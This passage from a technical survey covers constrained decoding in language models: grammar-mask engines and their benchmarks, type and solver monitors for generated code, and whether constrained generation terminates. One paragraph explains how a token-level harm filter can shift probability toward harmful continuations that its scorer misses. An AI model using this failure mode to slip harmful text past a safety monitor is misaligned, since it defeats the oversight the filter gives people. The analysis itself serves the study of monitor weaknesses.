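| LLGuidance | not reported | 1.4 ms |
| PSC | 7.8 minutes | 0.0024 ms |

Outlines is slow here because it tests every token during generation when the grammar is context-free. PSC's preparation can also take a lot of time and memory. For SQL, a database query language, it took 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory with the same vocabulary. Each combination of grammar and vocabulary needs this preparation only once, so a model's developer could do it and share the result. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) also prepare in advance, by compressing the set of tokens the engine has to search.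 This cut latency by up to 75 times and left an overhead of about 1.2 to 2 times on the hardest grammars.

Measurements of XGrammar's speed vary widely. Li and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds per mask for JSON with a fixed set of fields, but Dong and colleagues reported under 0.04 milliseconds. Li and colleagues translated their grammars into XGrammar's format by hand, which may have bypassed some of its optimisations, and they used a later version with a different parser. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) supports the lower figure. It found that XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each set of fields and reduced generation speed by 1.6% to 3.7% on most models. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare and was 9% to 13% slower on four of five models.

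A mask can also make generation faster. If the only valid field name starting with "na" is "name", the engine can write the remaining letters without running the model. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *JSONSchemaBench* that the same model took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token with Guidance, the framework that includes LLGuidance, and 15 to 17 without constraints.

### What the guarantee depends on

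The proof depends on the grammar, the engine's code, and how the engine handles the model's vocabulary, but no longer on the network.

The proof shows that a reply fits the grammar, which may differ from the language the grammar's author intended. Li and colleagues found that the SQL grammar distributed with SynCode had no NOT operator, so a model using it could not write some valid queries. Park and colleagues note that the Java grammar from the same source leaves out generic types such as List<List<T>>. Their lexer would misread this example because it always forms the longest possible terminal, so it treats the closing >> as a single operator.

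The engine also needs the exact text of every token. *GRID* (2026) notes that vocabularies store spaces as special markers, that some tokens represent a single byte, and that several tokens can have the same text, so a mask has to apply to token numbers rather than to text. GRID's fast method and its slow reference method use the same table of token texts, so comparing them can reveal errors in the fast method but not in the table. Two tokens may each supply one byte of a two-byte character such as "é", but GreatGramma's lexer assumes that each character lies within one token. This assumption caused some of the rejections of valid text that Li and colleagues observed.

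Errors in the engine itself can go in two directions. If the mask forbids a valid token, every finished reply is still valid, but the model may be unable to write the right answer. If the mask permits an invalid token, the invariant fails. Researchers have found both kinds of error, as well as crashes:

- SynCode forbade valid tokens in Go programs.
- Formatron rejected renamed columns in SQL and so accepted only 67% of valid queries.
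- XGrammar's 2024 version failed to compile the Java grammar, and on Python and Go it crashed or entered an infinite loop.
- LLGuidance refused the Go grammar as too complex.
- Outlines considered only the latest terminal and could misjudge tokens that span several, according to Dong and colleagues.

All exact engines must compute the same mask for the same grammar, so if two disagree, at least one has an error. Li and colleagues tested engines on 1,000 real files in each programming language, checking token by token that the mask permitted the next token. XGrammar, GreatGramma and PSC accepted at least 97% of the files in every language. But all these files were valid, so an engine that permitted every token would have scored 100%. Only the JSON tests included invalid examples (2,072), and the engines that completed these tests classified at least 99.6% of all the JSON examples correctly.

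Many engines also check only that the parser hasn't yet failed, and assume that some valid ending then exists. This is usually true, but it is false for a grammar that requires every record to contain another record of the same kind. That grammar has no valid text, so initiation fails, yet the parser could keep accepting nested records forever.

### JSON Schema coverage

Developers often describe the records they want in JSON Schema, a language for stating which fields a record must have and what each may contain. An engine has to translate the schema into a grammar, and it may support only some of JSON Schema's features.

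Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested several engines with Llama 3.2 1B. For each engine they counted how many schemas it accepted without an error and for how many it then produced a valid record. This table gives the results for schemas with 30 to 100 fields (medium) and 100 to 500 fields (hard):

| Engine | Medium: accepted | Medium: valid record | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid record |
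|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 38% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's row is not directly comparable because its service uses its own model. The service accepted few schemas but almost always produced a valid record for those it accepted. Geng and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and Google support only features they can enforce reliably.

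A gap between the two columns can come from a timeout as well as from an engine permitting an invalid token. Geng and colleagues counted any generation that took more than 40 seconds as a failure, which explains most of Outlines' losses.

To separate these causes, they used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features and marks each example record as valid or invalid. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories, but it permitted at least one invalid record in 38. Outlines had compilation errors in 42 categories and permitted invalid records in 8. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 and permitted invalid records in 1. For anyone relying on the guarantee, an error message is better than a schema that the engine accepts but enforces only in part, because partial enforcement means the developer has to check the finished record with a separate program.

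The Guidance project published the benchmark, and its own engine ranks first. The results date from January 2025, and several engines have changed since. Li and colleagues reported much higher scores for JSON in 2026, but they kept only schemas that their grammar converter handled correctly, so those scores don't measure how much coverage has improved.

### Valid records with false values

A grammar describes the form of a text. Suppose a schema requires a name and a whole number for the year of birth. The record {"name": "Alan Turing", "born": 1921} satisfies the schema, but Turing was born in 1912. The mask permits both years, and the model's probabilities determine which one the model writes.

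In tests on small models, *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* finds that a mask can turn the text "4.98" into the number 4.98 and make the model include a missing field. It can't repair errors that come from misunderstanding the instructions, such as leaving out a function call that the task needed.

Dong and colleagues report that XGrammar raised the share of well-formed function calls from Llama 3.1 8B from 62% to 100%. Li and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on a version of the same dataset and found that enforcing the schema raised the share of records that fully matched the reference answer from 55.6% to 68.7%. For SQL, a mask raised the share of queries that returned the right result only from 23.1% to 24.9%. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of the values separately from whether the record fits its schema.

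A program can still easily detect some errors in content, such as a variable that code uses but never declares. A context-free grammar can't express the rule that variables must be declared before use when names can have arbitrary length, because the parser would have to compare each name with the earlier declarations.

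## Type checkers, solvers and other monitors inside the decoding loop

A compiler can check that every variable is declared and that every value has the right type. The proof for grammar masks carries over to such rules if the software can correctly test whether a partial reply can still be completed in a way that follows them. A parser does this for a grammar, but finding such a test is the hard part for rules about meaning.

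### Does a valid ending exist?

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) equates this test with *realizability*, a problem from research on automatic programming that asks whether a set of programs contains one that meets a requirement. In the paper's introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd whole numbers with an even total. If the reply so far is 1+2, the decoder should forbid the token "+", because it would make the even number 2 part of the sum, whatever came next. The decoder should permit the token "2", because 1+22 breaks the rule but can still become 1+221. An ordinary checker can't make this distinction because it only works on finished replies.

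Realizability can be undecidable even when finished replies are easy to check. Suppose the reply must consist of three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add to 42. Checking an answer takes a few multiplications. But to choose the first token, the decoder would need to know whether an answer exists, which nobody knew until 2019, when mathematicians found one with 17-digit numbers. If the prompt can contain any polynomial equation, no algorithm can determine in every case whether it has a whole-number solution.

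A *monitor* is a program that reads the reply so far and accepts or rejects it. Nagy and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if every prefix it accepts is extendable, and *complete* if it accepts every extendable prefix. An unsound monitor can let the model write a prefix that no continuation turns into a valid reply, while an incomplete monitor makes some valid replies impossible to write.

As with a grammar mask, a reliable test at the end token makes every finished reply valid, even if the monitor is unsound. Nagy and colleagues also prove that adding a complete monitor to top-k or top-p sampling never lowers the probability of any valid reply.

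### Static analysis at chosen points

*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced *monitor-guided decoding*. The idea comes from code editors, which use *static analysis* to suggest method names as a programmer types. Static analysis works out facts about a program without running it, and it can read every file in a project, while a language model may have seen only the current file.

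A monitor for Java waits until the model writes a dot after an object's name. In one example, where another file defines the object's type, two models without the monitor called methods named `host` and `port`, which that type doesn't have. The monitor's analysis finds the names that do exist, including `withIp`, `withPort` and `newServerNode`, and a mask permits only tokens that begin one of them. The model picks "with", which leaves "Ip" and "Port" as possible endings. It then picks "Ip", an opening bracket marks the end of the name, and the monitor goes back to waiting for a dot.

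Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects, all published after the models' training data ended. They drew six completions at each test point and counted a success if at least one compiled with the rest of the project. The monitor raised the success rate of SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) from 60.0% to 73.0%. Text-davinci-003 (175 billion parameters) reached 62.7% without the monitor and 74.3% with it.

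Many programs still failed to compile, partly because this monitor acts only at dots, so it doesn't prevent a missing argument or a number in place of a string. Agrawal and colleagues also built monitors for other points, such as one triggered by the word `new` and one that forbids reading a file after closing it, but they tried these on only ten examples. The analysis relies on heuristics for unfinished code, which can suggest wrong names and leave out right ones. The monitor is therefore neither sound nor complete, and Agrawal and colleagues advise testing and human inspection of the generated code.

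### Types at every token

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, check every token against the type rules of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. They found that 94% of the compilation errors in the TypeScript their models generated were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so a grammar mask could prevent few of them.

Here is an unfinished program:

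```
let n: number = 12;
let note: string = "ok";
let s: string = n
```

The last line must end with a text, but n is a number. These are some possible next tokens:

| Next token | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | No | It would store a number in a variable for text |
| `ame` | No | There is no variable called `name` |
| `()` | No | `n` is not a function |
| `ote` | Yes | `note` is a text |
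| `.toString` | Yes | Calling this method turns the number into a text |

To accept `.toString`, the monitor must check whether any series of operations leads from a number to a text. Mündler and colleagues treat this as a search through a graph. Each node is a type, and each arrow is an operation that turns a value of one type into a value of another. From "number", the arrow for `.toString` leads to "function that returns a text", and the arrow for calling a function leads from there to "text". The monitor accepts the prefix if a path exists, whether or not the model goes on to follow it.

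The graph can be infinite because every function in TypeScript has a method `valueOf` that returns the function itself. If `f` returns a string, `f.valueOf` returns a function that returns a string, and each further `.valueOf` gives a longer type. The search therefore skips types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal, unless they contain a basic type it hasn't yet explored.

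This makes the monitor incomplete, because some valid programs need a path that the search skips. It remains sound, since every path the search finds corresponds to real code, which can use constants such as 0 or "" for any arguments an operation needs. The monitor can also block the end of a function until every branch returns something, and this causes no dead ends. If the function must return true or false, for example, the model can always write `return true;`.

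The software draws one token from the model's probabilities and checks it. If the check fails, the software removes that token and draws again. This gives the same distribution as computing a full mask, usually with far fewer checks.

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on writing short functions. The table adds up the programs that failed to compile, over all six models:

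| | HumanEval (3,816 programs) | MBPP (2,304 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 292 | 248 |
| No syntax errors (estimate) | 259 | 233 |
| Type constraint | 94 | 117 |

The type constraint results are partly an estimate too. The tool covers only part of TypeScript, so to approximate full coverage, Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the tool only to replace the others. The table therefore leaves out cases where the tool would have blocked a program that compiles. They also stopped each run after 300 seconds and counted whatever the model had written by then, so unfinished programs probably account for some of the remaining errors.

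A program that compiles can still be wrong, and on HumanEval the share of Gemma 2 27B's programs that passed the tests rose only from 69.5% to 71.2%. The gain was larger when the task was to repair a program that didn't compile, with the share for Gemma 2 9B rising from 24.0% to 34.9%.

### Searching a space of programs

Mündler and colleagues built their monitor for one rule in one language, but Nagy and colleagues' tool, ChopChop, accepts other rules. The user supplies a grammar and a *pruner*, a function that removes programs that break the rule from a set of programs. ChopChop computes the set of all programs that could begin with the current prefix, applies the pruner and checks whether any programs remain.

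These sets are usually infinite, so ChopChop describes them with definitions that refer to themselves. For sums of whole numbers, the definition is "S is a number, or S followed by + and a number". Pruning S to keep only odd numbers gives "an odd number, or the pruned S followed by + and an odd number". When the tool reaches the pruned S inside its own definition, it refers back to the expression it has already started on instead of expanding it forever. This way of reasoning about infinite objects is called *coinduction*, and it produces a finite description of the pruned set.

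The last check must show that the set contains at least one finished program, which many grammar engines only assume. ChopChop treats every set as empty until it finds a finished member, so it correctly reports a definition such as "T is T followed by + and 1" as empty.

**Equivalent programs.** In the first application, a model must rewrite a program without changing what it computes. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so ChopChop uses a list of rewriting rules, such as "x + y can become y + x". A data structure called an e-graph compactly stores the programs that the rules can produce from the original within a fixed budget, and the monitor permits only those programs.

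One task was to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale`. With only a grammar mask, CodeLlama-7B defined `start_scaled` and `end_scaled`, wrote their difference and stopped, leaving out the final `+ start`. The equivalence monitor would forbid the end token at that point. The grammar mask also failed to keep the model from writing conversational text. In this small language, a function call is a name followed by its arguments, so "Here is an equivalent refactored version" is a valid program. The equivalence monitor rejects it because the original program contains none of those names.

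**Types.** The second application enforces the type rules of a small part of TypeScript. Nagy and colleagues note that no monitor for this problem can be both sound and complete, and they chose a complete one. Their pruner never removes a well-typed program but can leave some ill-typed ones. For a function call, it prunes the arguments only after the model has written the function's name, which determines the argument types.

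They ran three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures. The table gives the number of successful runs, for the version of the equivalence task in which the prompt marked where the program should begin and end:

| Task | Runs | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop | Mündler and colleagues' tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 | not applicable |
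| TypeScript that compiles | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 | 1,035 |

In the TypeScript task, the grammar mask did worse than no constraint because its small grammar excludes many programs that would compile. This probably also explains why Mündler and colleagues' tool, which covers more of the language, did better than ChopChop. The difference was largest at temperature 1, where the models most often went outside the supported part of the language despite being instructed not to. The 72 tasks were the only ones in the benchmark that could be written in Nagy and colleagues' version of TypeScript.

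In the TypeScript task, ChopChop added between 64 and 204 milliseconds per token. CodeLlama-13B needs 81 milliseconds to produce a token on the same computer, so it took two to three times as long with the monitor. The best grammar engines add well under a millisecond. With ChopChop, 96.4% of the tokens passed on the first try, and checking the whole vocabulary would have taken far longer.

### Asking a solver about the program's values

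Types don't determine whether a program divides by zero. In C, the following function is dangerous because b could be 0:

```
int ratio(int a, int b) {
    return a / b;
```

Once the model has written the semicolon, no later text can make the division by b safe, although the line `if (b == 0) return 0;` before it would have. A monitor for this rule has to determine which values b can have whenever the program reaches the division. If the program changes b inside a loop, the monitor needs an inductive invariant of the loop. Inductive invariants are very hard to apply to the network, but they are useful for the program it writes, which is much smaller and has precise rules.

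*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) passes this work to an existing solver. It uses an *attribute grammar*, which attaches values to each part of a program, such as its type or the variables it can use, and has rules for how the values of the parts determine those of the whole. Unwritten parts of the program become *holes* that any code allowed by the grammar could fill. The software turns the grammar's rules into logical formulas, and the solver checks whether some way of filling the holes satisfies all of them.

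The solver can return yes or no, or it can time out. Software that treats a timeout as a no rejects some valid prefixes, while software that treats it as a yes accepts some that cannot be completed into a valid program. Maghera and colleagues call the second option speculative mode and rely on later checks to catch mistakes. Each check covers the entire prefix, so one successful check also verifies the earlier tokens whose checks timed out. If the last check on a finished program times out, that program remains unverified.

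A test of speculative mode used CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks in C. The rules forbade dividing by zero, using variables without a value, and using pointers that might be null (point to nothing). In one program, the model wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, and later read from the array with `arr[`. With the assertion deleted, the monitor rejected the `[`.

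Each check had a 5-second limit, which 22% to 25% of checks reached, depending on the temperature. Timeouts alone therefore added more than a second to the average check. When the solver finished in time, a "no" typically took 1 or 2 milliseconds and a "yes" between 1 and 2 seconds.

The difficulty of a check depended less on the program's length than on what was unfinished. After `arr[i`, the index could become i, i + 1, i * 2 or a longer name such as `ilist`, and the solver has to consider all of them. At the end of the statement only one possibility is left, so the same check is much easier. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking after each statement can be practical when checking after each token is not.

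The paper doesn't report how many of the 77 programs were correct or free of the forbidden errors, so the experiment shows the overhead of such checks and that they can catch errors, but not how much they improve the code. The rules don't include a full model of the computer's memory, so they can't ensure memory safety in general. A person has to write the rules, and an error in them would weaken the guarantee without warning.

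The two papers use "sound" differently. Maghera and colleagues prove that when the solver finds no valid continuation, none exists, and they call this soundness. In Nagy and colleagues' terms, it is completeness.

### Going back

A monitor can be correct at every step and still leave the model with a partial program it can't complete. In one of Nagy and colleagues' examples, a model declares a variable called `divisors` as a constant and several lines later tries to reduce it in a loop. The monitor can't reject the declaration, because many valid programs contain it. It can only block the later assignment, after the model has committed to its plan. Nagy and colleagues observed that models rarely recover from this, and instead fill the program with spaces or comments, or write deeply nested arithmetic until the monitor becomes too slow.

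The software can delete some text and try again, but it has to determine how much to delete. ChopChop goes back only one token. AGDecode has no backtracking, and when a check finds that earlier speculative tokens were a mistake, AGDecode can't identify which ones to replace. IterGen, a library for generating text with a grammar, lets the developer's program move back by a whole unit of the grammar. If a database query names a column that doesn't exist, for example, the program can return to the start of the column name and generate it again.

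Going back one unit makes sense when the mistake lies inside that unit. To fix the constant, the software would have to go back past the loop to the declaration. Going back also doesn't guarantee success. If each new attempt has a 30% chance of being valid, five attempts all fail about 17% of the time, and the software then has to stop without an answer or return one that breaks the rule.

The table compares the monitors for code. Each answer assumes that the trusted parts are correct.

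| Monitor | Rule | Can it accept a doomed prefix? | Can it reject a good one? | Trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Names after a dot exist | Yes | Yes | Editor's analysis |
| Mündler and colleagues | Program is well typed | No | Yes, if it needs complex types or unsupported features | Their 11,249 lines of Python, including a version of TypeScript's rules |
| Nagy and colleagues, equivalence | Program computes the same result | No | Only if the rewriting rules miss an equivalence | Grammar, rewriting rules, solver for infinite sets |
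| Nagy and colleagues, types | Program is well typed | Yes | Only if it uses unsupported features | Grammar, pruner, solver for infinite sets |
| Maghera and colleagues, timeout means no | No division by zero, null pointers or missing values | No | Yes | Rules for C, solver |
| Maghera and colleagues, timeout means yes | The same | Yes | No | Rules for C, solver |

### Monitors outside code

Some robots use a model that writes the robot's actions as tokens, so a monitor can forbid actions that would break a rule. SafeDec does this with rules written in a temporal logic, such as "always stay out of this area". An action token doesn't contain the robot's next position, so the monitor needs a model of the robot's motion to predict where each action leads.

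Realizability matters here too. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall once per second and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each time. If it has just moved 3 metres, it must move at least 2 metres next and then at least 1, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If the wall is 2.5 metres ahead, a monitor that checks only the next move would permit a move of 2 metres, and the robot would hit the wall on the move after that.

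A better monitor keeps the distance to the wall at or above v(v − 1)/2, where v is the length of the last move. This is an inductive invariant if the monitor forbids every action that would break it. Some allowed action always exists, because slowing down by 1 uses up v − 1 metres and reduces the required distance by the same amount. The proof depends on the motion model but not on the network. If the wheels slip and every move is 10% longer than predicted, a robot that starts braking with exactly the required 3 metres left needs 3.3 metres and hits the wall.

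For ordinary text, the equivalent of the motion model is usually a trained network that scores how harmful the text is, as in the safety budget of Ji and colleagues. If ending the reply uses none of the budget, every prefix within the budget is extendable, because the model can stop there. A filter that blocks any token that would exceed the budget is therefore sound and complete, and it needs no search. But the guarantee is about the score, so it covers actual harm only as far as the score is accurate.

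A filter can even make the model more likely to write harmful text that the scorer misses. Suppose that one reply in ten begins with words that lead only to harmful text, and that the scorer flags nine out of ten of the harmful continuations. Without a filter, 10% of replies are harmful. If the software discards each flagged reply and draws a new one, about 1% are harmful. But if the scorer doesn't flag the opening words and the filter removes flagged tokens one at a time, the decoder moves their probability to the harmful continuations that the scorer misses. Unless the model ends the reply early, 10% of replies are still harmful, and all of them stay within the budget.

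## Safety, liveness and whether constrained generation ever finishes

A mask guarantees that any finished reply is valid, but not that the model will finish. Under the nested-list grammar, the mask permits another `(` after every `(`, because closing brackets could still follow. A model that keeps choosing `(` breaks no rule but never completes a list.

### The half of the requirement that a mask enforces

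Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part comes with a recipe for finding the two parts. Take the property "the reply ends and is a valid list":

- The safety part contains every run whose finite beginnings could all still lead to a valid list.
- The liveness part contains every run that produces a valid list, and also every run that has left the safety part.

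A run that belongs to both parts produces a valid list, so the two parts together are equivalent to the original property. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning of a run can be continued into a run that belongs to it. The beginning either can still lead to a valid list or already violates the safety part.

For lists, the safety part requires that the reply can always be extended to a valid list and ends only when it is one. A grammar mask enforces exactly this. The endless reply `((((…` satisfies the safety part but not the liveness part.

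No mask can exclude the endless reply without also excluding some valid lists. A mask that permits every valid list must also permit `(` after any number of opening brackets, since each such prefix begins some valid list. More generally, if a mask ensures that every reply to a prompt ends, it also sets a maximum length. Suppose there were no maximum. The vocabulary is finite, so at least one first token begins arbitrarily long permitted replies. At least one of the tokens that can follow it also leads to arbitrarily long replies, and so on. Together, these tokens form an endless reply that the mask permits. This is an instance of König's lemma, from the 1920s.

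### Stopping a run or editing it

In 2000, Schneider proved a related limit for security monitors that watch a program run and can only halt it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It must halt any run that would violate the policy, and it does so after seeing only a finite beginning of the run. Because it must never halt a run that follows the policy, no such run can start with that beginning. Every violation therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

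Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. These *edit automata* can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, such as "the user receives either nothing or a complete list". If the user sees each token as the model writes it, the endless reply `((((…` violates this property, although every finite part of it could still be extended to a complete list. A monitor can enforce the property by holding back the text until the list is complete. The user then can't read the reply while the model writes it, and if the list never closes, the user waits forever while the model keeps running.

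A mask has some of the same power to edit. It removes tokens before they are output, and when it permits only one token, it in effect writes that token. It could therefore finish any list by permitting only closing brackets. A token limit can determine when to start closing, which the grammar doesn't.

### The probability that a reply ends

An endless reply can be possible and still have probability zero, just as a fair coin could land heads forever but almost surely won't. Theorists call a language model *tight* if its output ends with probability 1. Nowak and colleagues note that including an end token makes tightness possible but doesn't guarantee it.

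*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a model that is not tight. The model starts with the letter a. After an a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, a b with probability 0.2 and the end token with probability 0.1. After a b, it writes only b's. The output ends with probability 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7² × 0.1 + …, which is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. With the remaining probability of two thirds, the model reaches a b and never stops.

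For models with finitely many states, such traps are the only problem. Du and colleagues prove that the output of such a model ends with probability 1 exactly when every reachable state has some path to the end token. For models with infinitely many states, having such a path is not enough. In one of their examples, a recurrent network gives the end token a positive probability at every step, but that probability falls so quickly (0.5, 0.27, 0.12, ...) that the output ends with probability of only about 0.70. If the probabilities fall more slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the output ends with probability 1. The chance that it is still running after n steps is then 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, but so slowly that the average length is infinite.

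Du and colleagues also prove that transformers that sample from the plain softmax are tight. Attention takes weighted averages, so the vectors in a fixed transformer stay within a bounded region however long the text is. The end token's probability therefore never falls below some positive number ε. The chance that the model is still writing after n steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

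This theorem gives little information about when a reply will end, because ε may be extremely small. Its proof also requires every token to have positive probability, so it doesn't cover top-k, top-p or greedy decoding. Suppose a model writes "a" with probability 0.7 at every step, "b" with 0.2 and the end token with 0.1. Under plain sampling, the average reply has nine letters. Greedy decoding writes "a" forever, and top-k with k = 2 never ends because it always discards the end token.

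Something similar can happen with the default settings of real models. Iturbide and colleagues asked Qwen3 models for a number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation and used a mask that permitted only correctly formatted numbers. With these settings, the decoder could rarely choose the end token. Their algorithm searched for complete numbers that Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 could write and found none, although the model did write the beginnings of numbers.

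### When the mask is the reason a reply never ends

A mask can make a tight model run forever, because it removes the end token whenever the reply is incomplete. Suppose a model writes only brackets, and at every step it opens a list with probability 0.54, closes one with probability 0.36 and ends the reply with probability 0.10. Without a mask, it stops after about ten steps on average, usually with lists still open. If a mask forbids the end token while any list is open, rescaling raises the probability of opening another list to 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6 and the probability of closing one to 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4.

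We can calculate how often a reply that starts with one open list ever closes it. Let q be this probability. The model either closes the list at once, with probability 0.4, or it opens a second list, with probability 0.6. In the second case both lists have to close, which has probability q × q. So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

This equation has two solutions, 2/3 and 1. We can show by induction that the smaller one is correct. The probability of closing a list within zero steps is 0, which is below 2/3. If the probability of closing a list within n steps is at most 2/3, then the probability for n + 1 steps is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 2/3. The probability therefore never exceeds 2/3, so at least a third of the replies never end. With ten lists open, the chance that all of them close is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%.

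Raising the token limit hardly helps this model. A third of its replies are incomplete whether the limit is 100 tokens or 100,000. The replies that do end average five tokens, and only about one reply in a thousand ends after the hundredth token.

Formats without unlimited nesting don't have this problem under plain sampling. A finite automaton can check them, so every permitted prefix can be completed in at most m tokens, for some fixed m. In a transformer, the lower bound ε applies to every token, not just the end token, and a mask only raises the probabilities of the tokens it permits. The chance of finishing in the next m + 1 steps is therefore always at least ε to the power m + 1, so the reply ends with probability 1. For nested lists, the shortest ending gets longer with every opening bracket, so no such m exists.

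### Replies that get cut off or stuck

Nearly every system has a token limit, so a reply that would never end is cut off instead. Iturbide and colleagues model this by giving the end token probability 1 once the reply reaches the limit. They show that the texts a model can produce under some limit are exactly the prefixes it can write. A mask combined with an ordinary limit therefore guarantees only that the reply is the beginning of a valid text, such as `{"name": "Alan Tur`.

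The limit also cuts off replies that would have ended a few tokens later. An application can detect both cases if the software reports that the reply was stopped by the limit rather than the end token.

The third kind of failure is a *dead end*, a prefix that leaves the decoder with no token to choose. Iturbide and colleagues prove that, without a length limit, the probabilities of finishing, running forever and reaching a dead end add up to 1. In the earlier example, GPT-2 wrote a number from 0 up to 1 and finished with probability 0.566. It had probability 0 of running forever and about 0.434 of reaching a dead end.

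These dead ends occurred because the decoder kept only the 200 most probable tokens before applying the grammar mask. The grammar allowed the numbers either to end or to continue with more digits, but after "0.7" neither the end token nor any digit was among those 200, so the mask removed everything. Applying the mask first and then keeping the 200 most probable permitted tokens would have avoided every dead end, because an exact grammar mask always permits at least one token.

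When the order can't be changed, Iturbide and colleagues repair dead ends by backtracking. If the decoder gets stuck, the software removes the last token, permanently forbids it after that prefix, and chooses again. If GPT-2 gets stuck at "0.7", for example, the software forbids "7" after "0." and draws another digit. If no choices remain after that prefix, the software repeats this one step earlier. If it gets back to the empty reply and has no choices left, it reports that the model can't produce any valid text.

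The repair never removes a text that the model could have finished, but it changes the probabilities, much as the harm filter did by removing flagged tokens one at a time. Suppose half of a model's replies begin with B, and nine in ten of those get stuck, while all other replies finish. With backtracking, half of the finished replies still begin with B. If the software instead discarded each stuck reply and started again, only 9% of the finished replies (0.05 / 0.55) would begin with B.

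Backtracking can also be slow. To correct a mistake made 20 tokens earlier, the software first has to rule out every continuation of that mistake, and there could be about a million of those if each step has two choices. And backtracking doesn't prevent endless replies, because a model that keeps opening lists never reaches a dead end.

### Reserving tokens for the ending

A token limit can prevent all of these failures if the mask accounts for it from the start. The *distance* of a reply is the smallest number of tokens that would complete it. The mask permits a token only if the distance after adding it is at most the number of tokens left.

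The table shows this for the list grammar with a limit of six tokens, not counting the end token. Each bracket, comma and 1 is a separate token, and the model opens a list whenever it can.

| Reply so far | Tokens left | Distance | Grammar permits | Limit also permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 6 | 2 | `(` | `(` |
| `(` | 5 | 1 | `(` `)` `1` | `(` `)` `1` |
| `((` | 4 | 2 | `(` `)` `1` | `(` `)` `1` |
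| `(((` | 3 | 3 | `(` `)` `1` | `)` |
| `((()` | 2 | 2 | `)` `,` | `)` |
| `((())` | 1 | 1 | `)` `,` | `)` |
| `((()))` | 0 | 0 | end token | end token |

After the third bracket, the distance equals the number of tokens left, so the mask permits only tokens that bring the reply closer to its end.

"The distance is at most the number of tokens left" is an inductive invariant. It is true at the start if some valid text fits within the limit, and the mask permits only tokens that preserve it. Such a token always exists, because the first token of the shortest ending reduces both the distance and the number of tokens left by 1. When no tokens are left, the distance must be 0, so the reply is complete. The number of tokens left is the ranking function, as in the basic generation loop.

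As in bounded checking, the limit turns a liveness property into a safety property, and the proof again doesn't depend on the network. However, the model can't write any valid list longer than the limit. By the argument from König's lemma, every mask that guarantees an ending has to exclude valid lists beyond some length.

The calculated distance can be too high. If the vocabulary also contains the token `))`, three open lists can be closed with two tokens, but a program that counts three is still safe because an ending of three tokens also exists. It may start closing the lists earlier than necessary. An estimate that is too low would break the invariant.

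**A token limit for JSON.** *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) builds such a mask for grammars in which the parser can always choose the right rule by looking at one symbol, such as JSON's. Before generation, the software calculates the fewest tokens needed to complete each part of the grammar, which takes about 5 seconds. During generation, it adds up these numbers for everything the parser still expects. Because it counts each symbol separately, it can miss endings that use a combined token such as `))`.

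In the main test, two older models (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B) wrote records for 100 requests, with a limit of 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. These are the results for Gemma:

| Engine | Search method | Valid JSON | Same content as the reference | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Greedy | 1% | 0% | 22 ms |
| XGrammar | Greedy | 5% | 3% | 22 ms |
| Outlines | Greedy | 36% | 22% | 459 ms |
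| TruncProof | Greedy | 100% | 21% | 26 ms |
| TruncProof | Beam search | 100% | 37% | 61 ms |
| TruncProof | Tree search | 100% | 58% | 518 ms |

The other engines failed mainly because the models used up their output limit writing the spaces and line breaks that make JSON easier to read. Asking for compact output in the prompt raised the share of valid records from 1% to 8% without an engine, but lowered it from 36% to 17% with Outlines.

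Under greedy decoding, TruncProof produced no more correct records than Outlines. It completed the records that would have been cut off, but with the wrong content, because the model writes as if it had unlimited space until the mask forces it to close everything. For some applications this is worse, since a program that reads an incomplete record gets an error, but a shortened name or missing field in a complete record can go unnoticed.

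Search methods help TruncProof because they compare several ways of using the token limit. *Beam search* keeps the most probable partial replies at each step, here ten. *Tree search* tries continuations through to the end of the reply before choosing each token. Beam search made the other engines' results worse, with Outlines falling from 36% to 4% valid records. Kato and Tarashima suggest that many probable texts are invalid when the limit is short. When SynCode ran out of tokens, the incomplete records were more probable on average than the reference answers, so a search for probable text favoured them. With TruncProof, the replies that reached the limit were less probable than the reference answers, so the search could avoid them.

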